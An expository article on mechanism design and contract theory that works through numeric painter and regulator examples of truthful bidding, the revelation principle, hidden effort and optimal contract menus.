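# Eliciting truthful effort and cost bids from agents of unknown ability

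## What the buyer cannot see and why agents misreport

A buyer, or principal, who hires a stranger wants to know what the job would cost each candidate, and she wants the one she hires to work properly. The candidates, or agents, know their own costs and control their own effort, and they can lose money by telling her the truth about either. She therefore tends to need both mechanism design, which studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not, and contract theory, which studies how to pay for work that the payer cannot fully watch.

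Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a rule fixed beforehand turns those messages into an outcome, and in 1972 he added incentive compatibility (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). When a buyer wants work done, the messages are bids, which may be stated costs, promised levels of effort or even finished work. The rule determines from the bids who does the work, how much they do and what they are paid. A mechanism is incentive compatible, or truthful, when no agent gains by misreporting.

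The buyer's problem arises when the agent wants something different from her and also knows something she does not. Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that a buyer who could see everything would write a contract that controls the agent completely, however much his aims differed from hers.

### Ability, effort, cost and value

Suppose the job is painting a garden gate. Each painter has an ability type t, here the number of coats he can apply in an hour, and chooses an effort e, the number of coats he applies. If his time is worth $30 an hour, the job costs him c(e, t) = 30e/t. For painters with t equal to 3, 2 and 1.5, each coat costs $10, $15 and $20, so three coats cost $30, $45 and $60. The painted gate has value v to the buyer.

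| Quantity | When the agent knows it | When the buyer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability type t | Before he bids | Never directly; she infers it from bids and choices |
| Effort e | When he chooses it, usually after he has the job | Only if she can watch the work or count the coats |
| Cost c(e, t) | For any e, as soon as he knows t | Never in full |
| Value v | Often no sooner than the buyer | In advance for a standard job, after delivery for many others |

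The order of events also matters. In the basic model of Laffont and Martimort, the agent learns his type, the buyer offers a contract, the agent accepts or refuses, and if he accepts, they carry it out. The buyer knows how common each type is but not which type she faces. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, use a longer sequence with several agents. The buyer commits to her rules, each agent learns his type and reports one, the buyer picks at most one agent and sets a payment due on success, and that agent then decides whether to work. She has to commit first because agents who expected her to change the rules after reading their reports would report differently.

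The agent already has his ability when he makes the deal, but he chooses his effort afterwards. Economists call the problem of hidden ability adverse selection, or hidden knowledge, and the problem of hidden effort moral hazard, or hidden action. For example, an advocate has hidden knowledge if only he knows how difficult a client's case is, and he takes hidden action if he then skimps on preparation where the client cannot see it. A buyer can learn about ability by asking, or by offering choices and watching which one the agent takes. Asking doesn't work for effort, because the agent has not chosen it yet, so to influence it she has to pay on something that effort changes.

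Often the buyer sees only the combined result of an agent's ability and effort. In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1986 model of regulation, described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the regulator observes a firm's production cost, which equals an efficiency parameter minus the manager's effort. A cost of 80 could come from a parameter of 100 and an effort of 20, or from a parameter of 90 and an effort of 10. The regulator therefore cannot tell whether the firm is less efficient and its manager worked harder, or the firm is more efficient and its manager worked less.

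Rasmusen (2005), in the lecture slides *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge*, explains that if a city buying cable television just reimbursed whatever the work cost, the firm would always claim high costs and exert low effort. In his missile example, a government offers one deal to a firm with expensive technical problems and another to a normal firm. Each deal has its own cost target, but the fee is the same in both and just compensates the firm for working at the efficient level. A normal firm therefore gains by claiming to have problems, because it gets the easier target, reaches it with much less effort and still collects the full fee.

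So the typical lie is for an able agent to pose as a less able one. To prevent this, the buyer has to leave the able agent some profit for telling the truth, which economists call his information rent. The rent she must leave depends on what she asks of the less able types. She also faces a participation constraint, meaning that each type must expect to do at least as well by joining as by staying out.

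The rent depends on the agent knowing his type before he signs. In another of Rasmusen's games, the agent signs first and then learns whether conditions are good or bad, each with probability one half. The buyer's best contract leaves the agent about 0.11 ahead in good conditions and 0.11 behind in bad ones, so he gains nothing on average, because he had no private information when he signed. Effort can also come first. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) contrasts its own order, a private type followed by a hidden action, with a 2024 model by Krähmer in which the agent first invests in his type and the buyer then screens him, as when a painter takes a course before bidding.

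### Single crossing

To sort agents by ability, the buyer relies on a property of their costs, that extra effort costs the able less:

∂²c(e, t)/∂e∂t < 0

The condition means that the cost of one more unit of effort falls as ability rises. For the gate, the left side is −30/t², which is negative for every painter. Suppose the buyer offers $12 for a fourth coat. The fast painter accepts because the coat costs him $10, and the others decline because it would cost them $15 and $20. The buyer learns something about the fast painter's ability from his acceptance, without having to ask him.

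The single-crossing condition is named after a diagram that plots, for each type of agent, the combinations of work and pay he likes equally well. A less able agent needs more pay for each extra unit of work, so his curves are steeper, and each crosses an abler agent's curve only once. Laffont and Martimort also call this the Spence–Mirrlees property, after Michael Spence and James Mirrlees. The condition requires agents to differ in the cost of additional work, and a difference in total cost is not enough. A painter who lives next door and saves $5 in travel is cheaper for any number of coats, but if each coat costs him as much as it costs the others, no offer about extra coats will distinguish him from them.

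### A fixed task of known value

In the easy case, the buyer wants exactly three coats, can count them as they go on, and values the result at $100. Only the painters' costs of $30, $45 and $60 are hidden from her. If she asked each painter his cost and hired the lowest bidder at his quoted price, the fast painter would quote more than $30, because at $30 he would make no profit.

In a second-price reverse auction, the lowest bidder gets the job and the buyer pays him the second-lowest bid. The idea goes back to Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, which proposed using the second-best bid as the price in sealed-bid auctions. If everyone bids honestly, the fast painter wins, receives $45 and makes a $15 profit, which is his information rent. The other two earn nothing and spend nothing.

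No painter gains by changing his bid while the others keep theirs. If the fast painter bids $5, or $44, he still wins and still receives $45. If he bids $50, he loses the job and the $15 profit. The middle painter, whose cost is $45, loses whenever he bids above $30. If he bids below $30, he wins but receives only $30 for work that costs him $45. The slow painter would also have to bid below $30 to win, and he would lose $30 on the job.

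That checks only one set of bids. Painters bid without seeing each other's bids, so the table gives the middle painter's profit in dollars for several values of the lowest rival bid.

| Lowest rival bid | He bids 35 | He bids 45, his true cost | He bids 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 60 | +15 | +15 | +15 |

No row has a better entry than the one in the honest column. The general proof is short. A painter's own bid decides only whether he wins, and the lowest rival bid sets what he receives. He wants to win when that amount exceeds his cost and to lose when it falls short, and bidding his true cost gives him exactly that in every case. Underbidding changes the result only when he wins at a price below his cost. Overbidding changes it only when he loses a job that would have paid. (If the lowest rival bid equals his cost, he earns zero either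 way.)

In the usual tender, the winner is paid his own bid, so a fast painter raises his bid towards what he expects the next-lowest bidder to ask. If he guesses too high, a slower painter gets the job. Vickrey saw a real advantage in the second-price rule, because a bidder needs to assess only his own position, not the rest of the market.

Vickrey argued that a third-price rule would not improve on the second-price rule. In the painters example, the middle painter, whose cost is $45, could bid $29 against rival bids of $30 and $60, win, and receive $60. He would gain $15 by understating his cost, and the job would go to him instead of the lowest-cost painter.

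Vickrey's argument assumes that bidders do not collude. If the fast painter pays the middle one $5 to bid $60, the price rises from $45 to $60. The argument also assumes an honest buyer, since a buyer who invented a bid of $31 would cut the payment to $31. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids until all are in, and that the winner see the second-best bid. He was less sure about governments and large firms, where the winner and a corrupt official might together pay the second bidder to stand aside. He thought this would be a serious disadvantage of the method if nobody could prevent it.

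### Four things that break the result

The proof relied on several features of the gate job that most work lacks, one of which was a fixed amount of effort. Suppose a fourth coat is worth $13 to the buyer, so she wants it only from the fast painter, whose cost for it is $10. She announces that the winner must lay four coats if he bids $30 or less and three otherwise, and that the payment is still the second-lowest bid. If the fast painter bids $30, he receives $45 for work costing $40, a profit of $5. If he bids $40, he still wins but lays only three coats and makes $15. Lying is profitable because his bid now affects how much work he has to do as well as whether he wins. The buyer can fix this by paying extra for the fourth coat, but then she has to work out a schedule of work and pay for the different bids.

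The buyer may also be unable to see effort, such as how many undercoats a dry gate has. A painter who expects to get away with one coat has a cost of $10, $15 or $20 and bids that amount. The buyer pays $15 and gets a one-coat gate. Each bid is truthful about the job the painter intends to do, but the buyer wanted a different job. In the model of Bollini and colleagues, an agent can report a false type, see the contract it gets him, and then decide whether to work at all. Their truthfulness condition has to rule out gains from combining a false report with shirking, and their buyer pays only if the task succeeds.

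In an architectural competition, each architect draws up plans before the client picks one, and the losers go unpaid for their work. In the gate auction a loser lost nothing, and the proof relied on this in every case where losing was the right result. Without that, an architect has no safe bid. Once the drawings are done, their cost is sunk and any fee is better than none, so the client can learn little about that cost from the price an architect names. The architect's real decision came earlier, when he chose whether to enter and how hard to work based on his guess about the rivals.

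Sometimes the value of the work shows only afterwards. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give the example of a brand that pays a social media influencer for a post. Nobody knows in advance how many sales the post will bring, and the brand has to choose between a flat fee and a payment tied to views or purchases. They raise the same question about an AI agent that writes marketing copy, since its provider usually charges by the token (the unit of text a model processes) or by subscription, whatever the copy achieves. A cost auction can pick badly here. Suppose a success is worth $100, one influencer costs $30 and succeeds three times in ten, and another costs $45 and succeeds nine times in ten. The lowest-cost rule hires the first, which yields $30 of value on average and only covers its cost, even though the second yields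 $90 on average and leaves $45 after its cost.

### How strong a promise of truthfulness

The gate auction is truthful in an unusually strong sense, and in harder settings the buyer often has to settle for less. Economists distinguish three grades:

- A mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful if an honest report is each agent's best choice whatever the other agents report.
- It is ex post truthful if honesty is each agent's best choice when the others are honest too, whatever their types turn out to be.
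- It is Bayesian truthful if honesty is best on average, given that the others are honest and given how likely each of their types is.

Bayesian truthfulness gives the buyer the most freedom in designing her rules, but it depends on agents having sound beliefs about each other. For a single task with hidden types and hidden effort, Bollini and colleagues prove that the best dominant-strategy mechanism earns her as much as the best Bayesian one.

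The first two grades coincide under private values, where each agent's own information settles what the deal is worth to him, as *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) shows. They differ when values are interdependent. Suppose three builders bid to repair an old wall, and each has checked a different part of it for rot. What one of them found changes what the job would cost the other two. If the buyer sets prices from all three reports, one builder's lie can leave an honest rival with a price that does not cover his costs, so honesty is no longer safe against every possible report. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) makes this argument for auctions, where the lie makes an honest bidder pay too much, and therefore adopts ex post truthfulness as the strongest standard available.

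Ex post requirements can be too strict. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) examines a sale between one buyer and one seller whose values depend on each other's information. It describes a case in which the only rule that is ex post truthful and never leaves either side worse off after the fact is never to trade and never to pay. The paper instead uses Bayesian truthfulness and requires only that each party, knowing his own information, does not expect to lose on average by taking part.

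## Reducing the search to truthful reports: the revelation principle

A buyer looking for the best rules could hold a sealed tender, an open auction, several rounds of haggling or a competition between finished designs, each with endless variants. Any such mechanism may have an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing on his own. Under the revelation principle, the result of any equilibrium can also be reached by a direct mechanism, which asks each agent only for his type. In that direct mechanism, each agent does best by telling the truth as long as the others do. Where the principle holds, the buyer can therefore search among truthful direct mechanisms alone without missing a better result.

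### The simulation argument

In the usual tender, the winner receives the amount he bid. Two painters compete to paint the gate, and each believes the other's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $30 and $60. In equilibrium, each bids halfway between his own cost and $60, so a painter whose cost is $40 bids $50.

Now the buyer changes the procedure. She asks each painter for his cost, works out the bid he would have made in the tender, and enters that bid for him. The painter whose cost is $40 has these options:

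| Cost he reports | Bid the buyer enters | Chance of winning | Profit if he wins | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $45 | 1 | $5 | $5.00 |
| $40 (true) | $50 | 2/3 | $10 | $6.67 |
| $50 | $55 | 1/3 | $15 | $5.00 |

He has no reason to pad his report, because the buyer already adds the padding he would have chosen. He could also have bid $45 or $55 in the original tender, and he preferred $50.

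The general proof makes the same point with symbols, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set it out in a few lines. Let m(t) be the message that an agent of type t sends in the equilibrium of the original mechanism, M the messages of the others, y the rule that turns messages into an outcome, and U the agent's payoff. Since m(t) is his best message, it does at least as well as the message any other type r would have sent:

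E[U(y(m(t), M), t)] ≥ E[U(y(m(r), M), t)] for every r

Agents report their types, and the new mechanism applies y to the messages those types would have sent. The left side of the inequality is then the agent's expected payoff from reporting honestly, and the right side is his expected payoff from claiming to be r, so the inequality is the condition for truthfulness. The same argument works for dominant strategies, except that the inequality holds for every M instead of on average.

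Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, and several people then independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) lists Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin; Harris and Townsend; Holmström; Rosenthal; and himself, with papers dated from 1977 to 1981. He also credits ideas of Robert Aumann from 1974.

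His lecture uses a small sale to show how the principle is useful. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $100 or $20 to the only possible buyer. All the values are equally likely, and each party knows only his or her own. They should trade unless the owner's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and sets the price halfway between them. An owner whose value is $0 lies, because he expects $30 if he is honest and $45 if he claims $80.

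Myerson tests whether another way of bargaining could avoid this by considering every plan that treats the two sides alike. Call an owner with value $0, or a buyer with value $100, eager. Let q be the chance of a trade when just one side is eager, and y the eager side's profit from that trade. Two eager parties always trade, at $50. An eager owner then tells the truth only if 0.5qy + 25 ≥ 0.5q(100 − y), and the reluctant side takes part only if y is at most 20. These two conditions limit q to 5/6, so a worthwhile trade fails to happen with probability at least 1/12. By the revelation principle, this limit applies to any bargaining procedure that treats the sides alike.

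The plan also depends on the two parties reporting separately. If the eager owner learned before making his own report that the buyer had reported $100, he would expect about $67 from lying and only $50 from honesty.

### Adding hidden effort

Myerson's 1982 extension covers agents who also choose an effort that the buyer cannot see. Myerson imagines a trustworthy mediator to whom each agent reports his type in confidence. The mediator works out what each agent would have said in the original mechanism, including any lies, and how the mechanism would have responded. The mediator then recommends to each agent the effort he would actually have made, even if the original mechanism would have instructed otherwise. An agent who wanted to lie to the mediator or ignore the recommendation would also have wanted to change his strategy in the original mechanism, and in equilibrium no agent does. So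 the buyer can consider only mechanisms in which agents are honest, meaning they report their types truthfully, and obedient, meaning they follow the mediator's recommendations.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, write out the condition that such a mechanism has to satisfy. Let π(x, a | r) be the chance that the buyer sets terms x and recommends effort a after a report of r, and let V(x, a, t) be the payoff of an agent whose true type is t. For every t and r,

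Σ π(x, a | t) V(x, a, t) ≥ Σ π(x, a | r) max V(x, a′, t)

where the sums run over all terms and recommended efforts, and the maximum is over every effort a′ the agent could choose. The maximum is there because an agent who has misreported need not follow the recommendation that comes with the false type. When types, terms and efforts are finite in number, the buyer's whole problem becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimization that computers solve quickly. Gan and colleagues extend the method to buyers with a continuous range of terms.

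### Double deviations

Checking honesty and obedience separately can miss cases where an agent gains only by lying and shirking together. Suppose the buyer sees only whether a project succeeds or fails. Hard work costs the agent 4. An able agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if he works hard and 0.8 if he does not. For a less able agent, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. The buyer wants both to work hard and offers two contracts. The contract meant for the less able agent pays 10 on success. The one meant for the able agent pays 40 on success but charges a fee of 26 whatever the outcome.

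The less able agent behaves as she hopes. He expects 4 from working hard under his own contract, 3 from slacking under it, and at most 2 from the other contract. These are the able agent's expected profits:

| Contract he takes | Works hard | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| His own (40 on success, fee 26) | 6 | 6 |
| The less able agent's (10 on success) | 5 | 8 |

The able agent gains nothing by slacking under his own contract, or by misreporting and still working hard. If he misreports and slacks, he still succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns 8 in expectation. The contract he gets by misreporting pays 10 for success, to motivate an agent whose chance of success rises by 0.5 when he works. Working raises that agent's expected payment by 5, but it raises the able agent's by only 1, because his chance of success rises by only 0.1.

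Cutting the fee to 24 raises the able agent's profit from honesty to 8, and he no longer gains from the double deviation. No other fee works with a payment of 40, because the able agent misreports and slacks if the fee is higher, and the less able agent prefers the able agent's contract if it is lower. Even at 24, the buyer relies on ties, since both agents are indifferent between the two contracts and the able one is also indifferent between working and slacking. She can make the preferences strict by paying 50 on success and charging a fee of 32.5. The able agent then expects 8.5 from honest work and 7.5 from slacking, while the less able agent would expect only 3.5 from that contract. But if the able agent fails, he now loses the 32.5 fee, and he may not have that much money.

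With many types and many possible efforts, there are too many such deviations to list. An ordinary direct mechanism recommends an effort to each type that reports honestly. To deal with the deviations, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, also specify what type t should do after claiming to be type r, which must be what type t would then want to do. They prove that the buyer loses nothing by using recommendations of this kind.

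In their model, an agent chooses a whole probability distribution over outputs. Let m(s, r) be the distribution that type s picks after reporting r, C(s, m) its cost to him, and C′ the rate at which that cost changes as ability rises, which is negative. Their condition, generalized integral monotonicity, is that for all t and r

∫ from r to t of [C′(s, m(s, r)) − C′(s, m(s, s))] ds ≥ 0

As an agent's ability rises from r to t, each small step lowers the cost of his work. The condition requires the total saving to be at least as large when he reports honestly at every step as when he keeps reporting r. In the two-type example, each total is the difference between the two agents' payoffs. With the fee at 26, the able agent's payoff exceeds the less able agent's by 6 − 4 = 2 if both are honest and by 8 − 4 = 4 if both claim to be less able, so the contracts fail the condition. With the fee at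 24, both differences are 4, so the contracts satisfy it.

Castro-Pires and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The buyer starts with the output she wants from each type and works out the profit each type must get. She then finds the payments that make honest agents obey, and calculates what each type would do under every other type's contract. Finally, she checks the integral for each pair of types. If it is negative for any pair, no set of contracts will get her that output.

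If the buyer could see effort, an agent who claimed to be type r would have to do what she asked of type r. When ability scales the cost of work up or down, the condition for truthful reporting then reduces to the familiar rule that abler types must do costlier work. With hidden effort, that rule isn't enough. In one example, the schedule that would be best with visible effort needs a success bonus that shrinks as ability rises among the least able types, which violates the condition. The condition holds if an agent who overstates his ability then chooses costlier work and one who understates it chooses less costly work, though it can also hold otherwise. Contracts that let abler types keep a larger share of extra output tend to have this effect.

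### When the bid is the work itself

In a contest, agents submit finished work instead of a report, so there may seem to be no report to make truthful. Wu (2016), in *A note on the definition of Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a mechanism*, argues that the revelation principle can fail when agents' strategies are costly actions. His example is a labour market in which two workers compete for one job and can use education to show that they are able.

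Suppose two workers compete for a job worth 30, and a diploma costs an able worker 10 and a less able one 20. The firm hires whoever has a diploma and tosses a coin if both or neither do. Whatever the rival does, a diploma raises a worker's chance of getting the job by one half, which is worth 15. An able worker therefore gets a diploma and a less able one does not, so the firm hires the abler of the two. In Wu's direct version, the firm asks the workers how able they are. Claiming to be able is still worth 15 but costs nothing, so both workers claim it and the firm tosses a coin.

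But this direct version leaves out the diploma, which was part of the original outcome. In a faithful version, the worker reports his ability, and if he says he is able, the firm tells him to get a diploma and considers him able only if he does. A less able worker who lied would lose 20 getting the diploma and gain only 15, so he tells the truth. In the direct version of an architectural competition, each architect would report his ability, and the client would tell him how elaborate a set of drawings to submit.

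Wu rejects this reply, arguing that the designer would have to know each agent's strategy, which is private. But the firm only needs to know the rule that able workers get diplomas and less able ones don't. It can work out that rule from the wage and what a diploma costs each type, both of which the model already takes as known. The firm can know the rule without knowing which workers are able.

In a later paper, *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action*, Wu (2020) does allow the designer to recommend actions. He argues that an agent would rather report a false type, ignore the recommendation and do what he would have done anyway, because the outcome is the same and his type stays private. His argument assumes that the designer ignores disobedience, although in his model she sees the action and could make the outcome depend on it. It also assumes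 a taste for privacy that the agents' payoffs leave out. And if different types act differently, as the two kinds of worker do, the agent's action reveals his type whatever he reported. So neither paper overturns the principle. Still, a buyer can't replace a contest with a questionnaire and keep the same result.

The direct version of a contest may not make the designer's search any easier, though. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, notes that a designer can rebuild a mechanism with costly signals so that the agent first reports his type and is then asked for the signal he would have sent. The principle therefore holds in what Kephart calls a weak sense. But the designer must still decide which signal each type should send, and Kephart points out that this can be computationally very hard.

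### What the principle leaves open

The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but there may be others. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, agents may do better in an untruthful equilibrium, and so may not play the one the buyer intended. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example with two agents, each of type 0 or 1, who care only about doing the same as each other. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying, which is worse for the buyer. The buyer can eliminate the lying equilibrium by adding a third message, C. The payoffs make C better than lying, and once no one lies, honesty is better than C. No direct mechanism can do this, because it has only as many messages as there are types.

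Whitmeyer proves that a buyer can replace any mechanism with a truthful direct one without loss in every setting only if she judges each mechanism by the equilibrium she likes best. He assumes that her judgement varies smoothly with the set of payoffs she might get. A more cautious buyer may prefer a mechanism that isn't direct.

Side bets can rule out untruthful equilibria when types are independent, each agent knows what the deal is worth to him, and payments can be as large as necessary. Suppose each of two painters is fast with probability one half. The buyer adds a bet in which the first painter wins a sum from the second if their reports match and loses the same sum if they differ. If the second painter is honest, the bet is worth nothing on average to the first, whichever type he reports. If the second reports "fast" too often, the first gains by reporting "fast" too, and the second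 then wants to switch. With high enough stakes, both painters must therefore report "fast" about half the time in equilibrium, and against such a rival each does best by telling the truth. Whitmeyer's full construction, in which the stakes grow at different rates for different agents, yields a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful and gives the buyer almost the same payoff as before.

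A further difficulty arises if the agents know how common each type is and the buyer does not. Suppose one agent has no hidden ability but knows these odds and wants the same outcome as the buyer. The buyer does well to let him choose the outcome, but a mechanism that asks agents only for their types cannot use what he knows. The buyer could also ask him for the odds, but then his "type" includes everything he believes about the others.

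The principle also does not guarantee that the truthful mechanism is simple, fast or even computable, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out. The lecture notes add that direct mechanisms are rare in practice, and that an indirect one may be simpler and harder for bidders to rig by colluding. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the usual approach as a detour, in which the economist first finds the best direct mechanism and then translates it into a more realistic one. The first step can be hard. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, show that finding the best truthful mechanism without randomization can be NP-hard with only three possible outcomes, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. If the buyer may use lotteries, a linear program can find the best mechanism.

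### Reports that cost something or can be checked

The simulation argument assumes that any type can claim to be any other at no cost. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, dropped that assumption. They let the types an agent can claim depend on his true type, and worked out when the revelation principle still holds.

A grading example, based on one from Zhang and colleagues, shows how the revelation principle can fail. Suppose painters come in grades 1, 2 and 3, and each can make his portfolio look at most one grade better than it is. The buyer wants to hire grades 2 and 3. If she accepts everyone who looks like grade 2, grade 1 painters get in. If she accepts only those who look like grade 3, grade 2 painters can get in by making their portfolios look better, but grade 1 painters can't. This rule selects the painters she wants only because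 some of them misrepresent themselves, and no truthful rule would do the same. When agents all want the same outcomes, the principle holds exactly when, for any three types, if the first can pass for the second and the second can pass for the third, then the first can pass for the third.

Lies may also be possible but expensive. In Kephart's inspection game, a seller has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and a sale is worth 20 to her. Making decent produce look fresh costs her 10. Making rotten produce look decent also costs 10, and making it look fresh costs 30. The buyer wants any crate that isn't rotten. If he accepts whatever looks fresh or decent, the seller of a rotten crate spends 10 to disguise it and gains 10 overall. If he accepts only what looks fresh, she won't spend 30 to gain 20, but the seller of a decent crate will spend 10 to make it look fresh. He then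 buys exactly the crates he wanted, although the seller of a decent crate wastes 10 on the disguise. No rule that leads sellers to show their crates truthfully can sort them correctly.

Kephart and Conitzer (2021) give conditions under which the revelation principle holds even though reporting is costly. In practice, a buyer of work may do better with a standard she knows agents will strain to meet, for example by cramming for an exam or polishing a portfolio, than with one she expects them to meet honestly.

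### Several buyers, or one who cannot commit

The revelation principle can also fail when an agent works for two buyers at once. Each buyer could ask for his ability, but what he wants from one depends on what the other has offered. According to the lecture notes, messages that no agent would send in equilibrium are useless with a single buyer but can support extra equilibria with two. Two truthful direct mechanisms, one for each buyer, may not reproduce these equilibria.

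For a buyer working alone, the most important condition is that she keeps her promise to use a report only as the original mechanism would have used it, because the simulation depends on that promise. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) study a regulator who hires the same firm in two periods and cannot make that promise. As in their 1986 model, the firm's cost is its efficiency parameter minus its manager's effort.

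Suppose effort e burdens the manager with trouble and lost leisure equivalent to e²/20. The efficient effort is then 10, with a burden of 5. This year the regulator pays a flat 95. A firm with a parameter of 90 gets its cost down to 80 and makes 95 − 80 − 5 = 10. The regulator can now infer its parameter, and next year she offers 85 for the same job, so the firm makes nothing.

Suppose the firm lets its cost rise to 81 this year instead. Its effort drops to 9, with a burden of 4.05, and it makes 9.95. The regulator infers that its parameter is 91 and offers 86 next year for a cost of 81. The firm can again meet that cost with an effort of 9, and it makes 0.95. Hiding its ability therefore loses the firm 0.05 this year and gains it 0.95 next year.

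She could offer an extra 0.90 this year for a cost of 80, which is just enough to make the efficient firm report truthfully. But then a firm with a parameter of 91 can also reach 80, with an effort of 11 and a burden of 6.05. It makes 9.85 instead of 9, then turns down next year's contract. A slightly less able firm can do the same with any payment she offers the abler firm to reveal itself.

Laffont and Tirole prove that when ability varies continuously, no first-period scheme gets every firm to reveal its ability. When the range of abilities is narrow, the regulator's best first-period scheme leaves many types hard to tell apart. The underlying problem, which they call the ratchet effect, is that a firm that performs well today faces a more demanding contract tomorrow, so it holds back. A regulator who could commit to future contracts would offer the same scheme in both periods and ignore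 what she learned in the first.

Often she can't commit to a contract, for instance because the next administration is free to rewrite it. Private firms have this problem too. Laffont and Tirole repeat a colleague's account of garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

Economists have partly restored the principle for such buyers. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that a buyer with one agent can still use a direct mechanism, but the agent may report truthfully only some of the time, which leaves her unsure of his type. According to the summary of their later work in *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026), a neutral go-between can also help by controlling what she sees. According to the same summary, Doval and Skreta (2022) identified a set of direct mechanisms that reproduces every equilibrium outcome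 under limited commitment. The buyer's search is then much as before, except that whatever she plans to do after reading the reports must still be her best choice once she has read them.

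## Setting effort and pay for each ability level

By the revelation principle, a buyer who faces one agent and keeps her promises can limit herself to a menu of contracts with one entry for each ability type. Each entry states an effort and a payment, and each type must be willing to pick the entry meant for him. It is easiest to see what the entries should be when the buyer can measure effort and write it into the contract.

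### Two ability levels

Suppose each unit of effort is worth $12 to the buyer, and effort e costs the agent te²/2 in total, where t is lower for a more able agent. The buyer thinks the agent is equally likely to be able (t = 1) or less able (t = 2).

If she knew which agent she faced, she would ask for effort until one more unit cost him $12. The cost of one more unit is te, so she would want 12 units from the able agent and 6 from the less able one. She would pay the agent his cost, $72 or $36, and keep the same amount, an average of $54.

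If she offers those two deals without knowing t, the able agent takes the one meant for the less able agent, which pays $36 for six units that cost him only $18. To get 12 units from him, she has to pay him $90, which leaves him the same $18 profit. Her average profit falls to $45.

The principal does better by asking less of the less able agent, because this reduces the rent she must leave the able one. If she asks the less able agent for e units of effort and pays his cost of e², the able agent could do the same work at a cost of e²/2 and keep the remaining e²/2 as rent.

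| Effort asked of the less able agent | Value less cost of his work | Able agent's rent | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $36 | $18.00 | $45.00 |
| 5 | $35 | $12.50 | $47.25 |
| 4 | $32 | $8.00 | $48.00 |
| 3 | $27 | $4.50 | $47.25 |
| 0 | $0 | $0.00 | $36.00 |

Going from 6 units to 5 wastes $1 of value when the agent is less able and saves $5.50 of rent when he is able. The next unit wastes $3 and saves $4.50, and the one after that wastes more than it saves. In symbols, her average profit is

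½(72 − e²/2) + ½(12e − e²)

which is highest where 12 − 2e = e, at e = 4. So she offers 12 units for $80 or 4 units for $16. The able agent makes $8 on either contract. The less able agent breaks even on his own and would lose $64 on the other. She asks the able agent for the efficient 12 units because no one is tempted to pose as him, so changing his effort saves no rent.

For both agents to report their ability truthfully, the abler one must do at least as much work as the other, whatever the buyer wants. Suppose x units of work cost the able agent x²/2 and the less able agent x². The buyer asks the able agent for a units at payment p, and the less able agent for b units at payment q. The able agent reports truthfully if p − a²/2 ≥ q − b²/2, and the less able agent does if q − b² ≥ p − a². Adding the two conditions gives a² ≥ b², so a ≥ b.

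The buyer's condition for the less able agent can also be written as 12 = 3e, so she treats him as if his t were 3 instead of 2. Economists call this 3 his virtual cost. It is his own cost plus the rent that his work obliges her to leave to the able agent. According to Laffont and Martimort, the added amount is the gap between the two cost parameters times ν/(1 − ν), where ν is the chance that the agent is able. If nine agents in ten are able, the added amount is 9, and she asks the less able agent for about 1.1 units. If one in ten is able, she asks him for about 5.7.

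She may also decide not to hire the less able agent, which Laffont and Martimort call shutdown. Suppose any agent could earn K dollars elsewhere, so that she has to pay each type K more. She makes 48 − K on average if she offers both contracts and (72 − K)/2 if she offers only the 12-unit contract, so she drops the smaller contract once K exceeds $24.

As with the ratchet effect, the menu works only if the buyer doesn't change the terms later. Once an agent picks the 4-unit contract, two more units from him would be worth $24 to her and cost him $20, so she would gain by offering him $20 for them. But an able agent who expected that offer would also pick the 4-unit contract, and make $18 instead of $8.

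The buyer has less reason to cut the less able agent's effort when the able agent has to earn a good profit anyway. Suppose only the able agent has another offer, worth $12.50. Holding his rent to $8 is then pointless, so the buyer can ask the less able agent for 5 units, at which the able agent would gain exactly $12.50 by posing as less able. If the other offer is worth between $18 and $72, she asks the less able agent for the efficient 6 units.

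Laffont and Martimort reach a similar result when agents can invest in their ability. Suppose an agent who does not yet know his type can take a $2 course that raises his chance of being able from one quarter to one half. Suppose also that the buyer can never make him lose money on the job. The course is worth one quarter of the rent to him, so a rent of $8 is just enough to persuade him to take it. If the course cost $3.125, the buyer would have to raise the rent to $12.50, and she would again ask the less able agent for 5 units. Laffont and Martimort conclude that models with such investment tend to have larger rents and less distortion of effort.

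### A continuous range of ability

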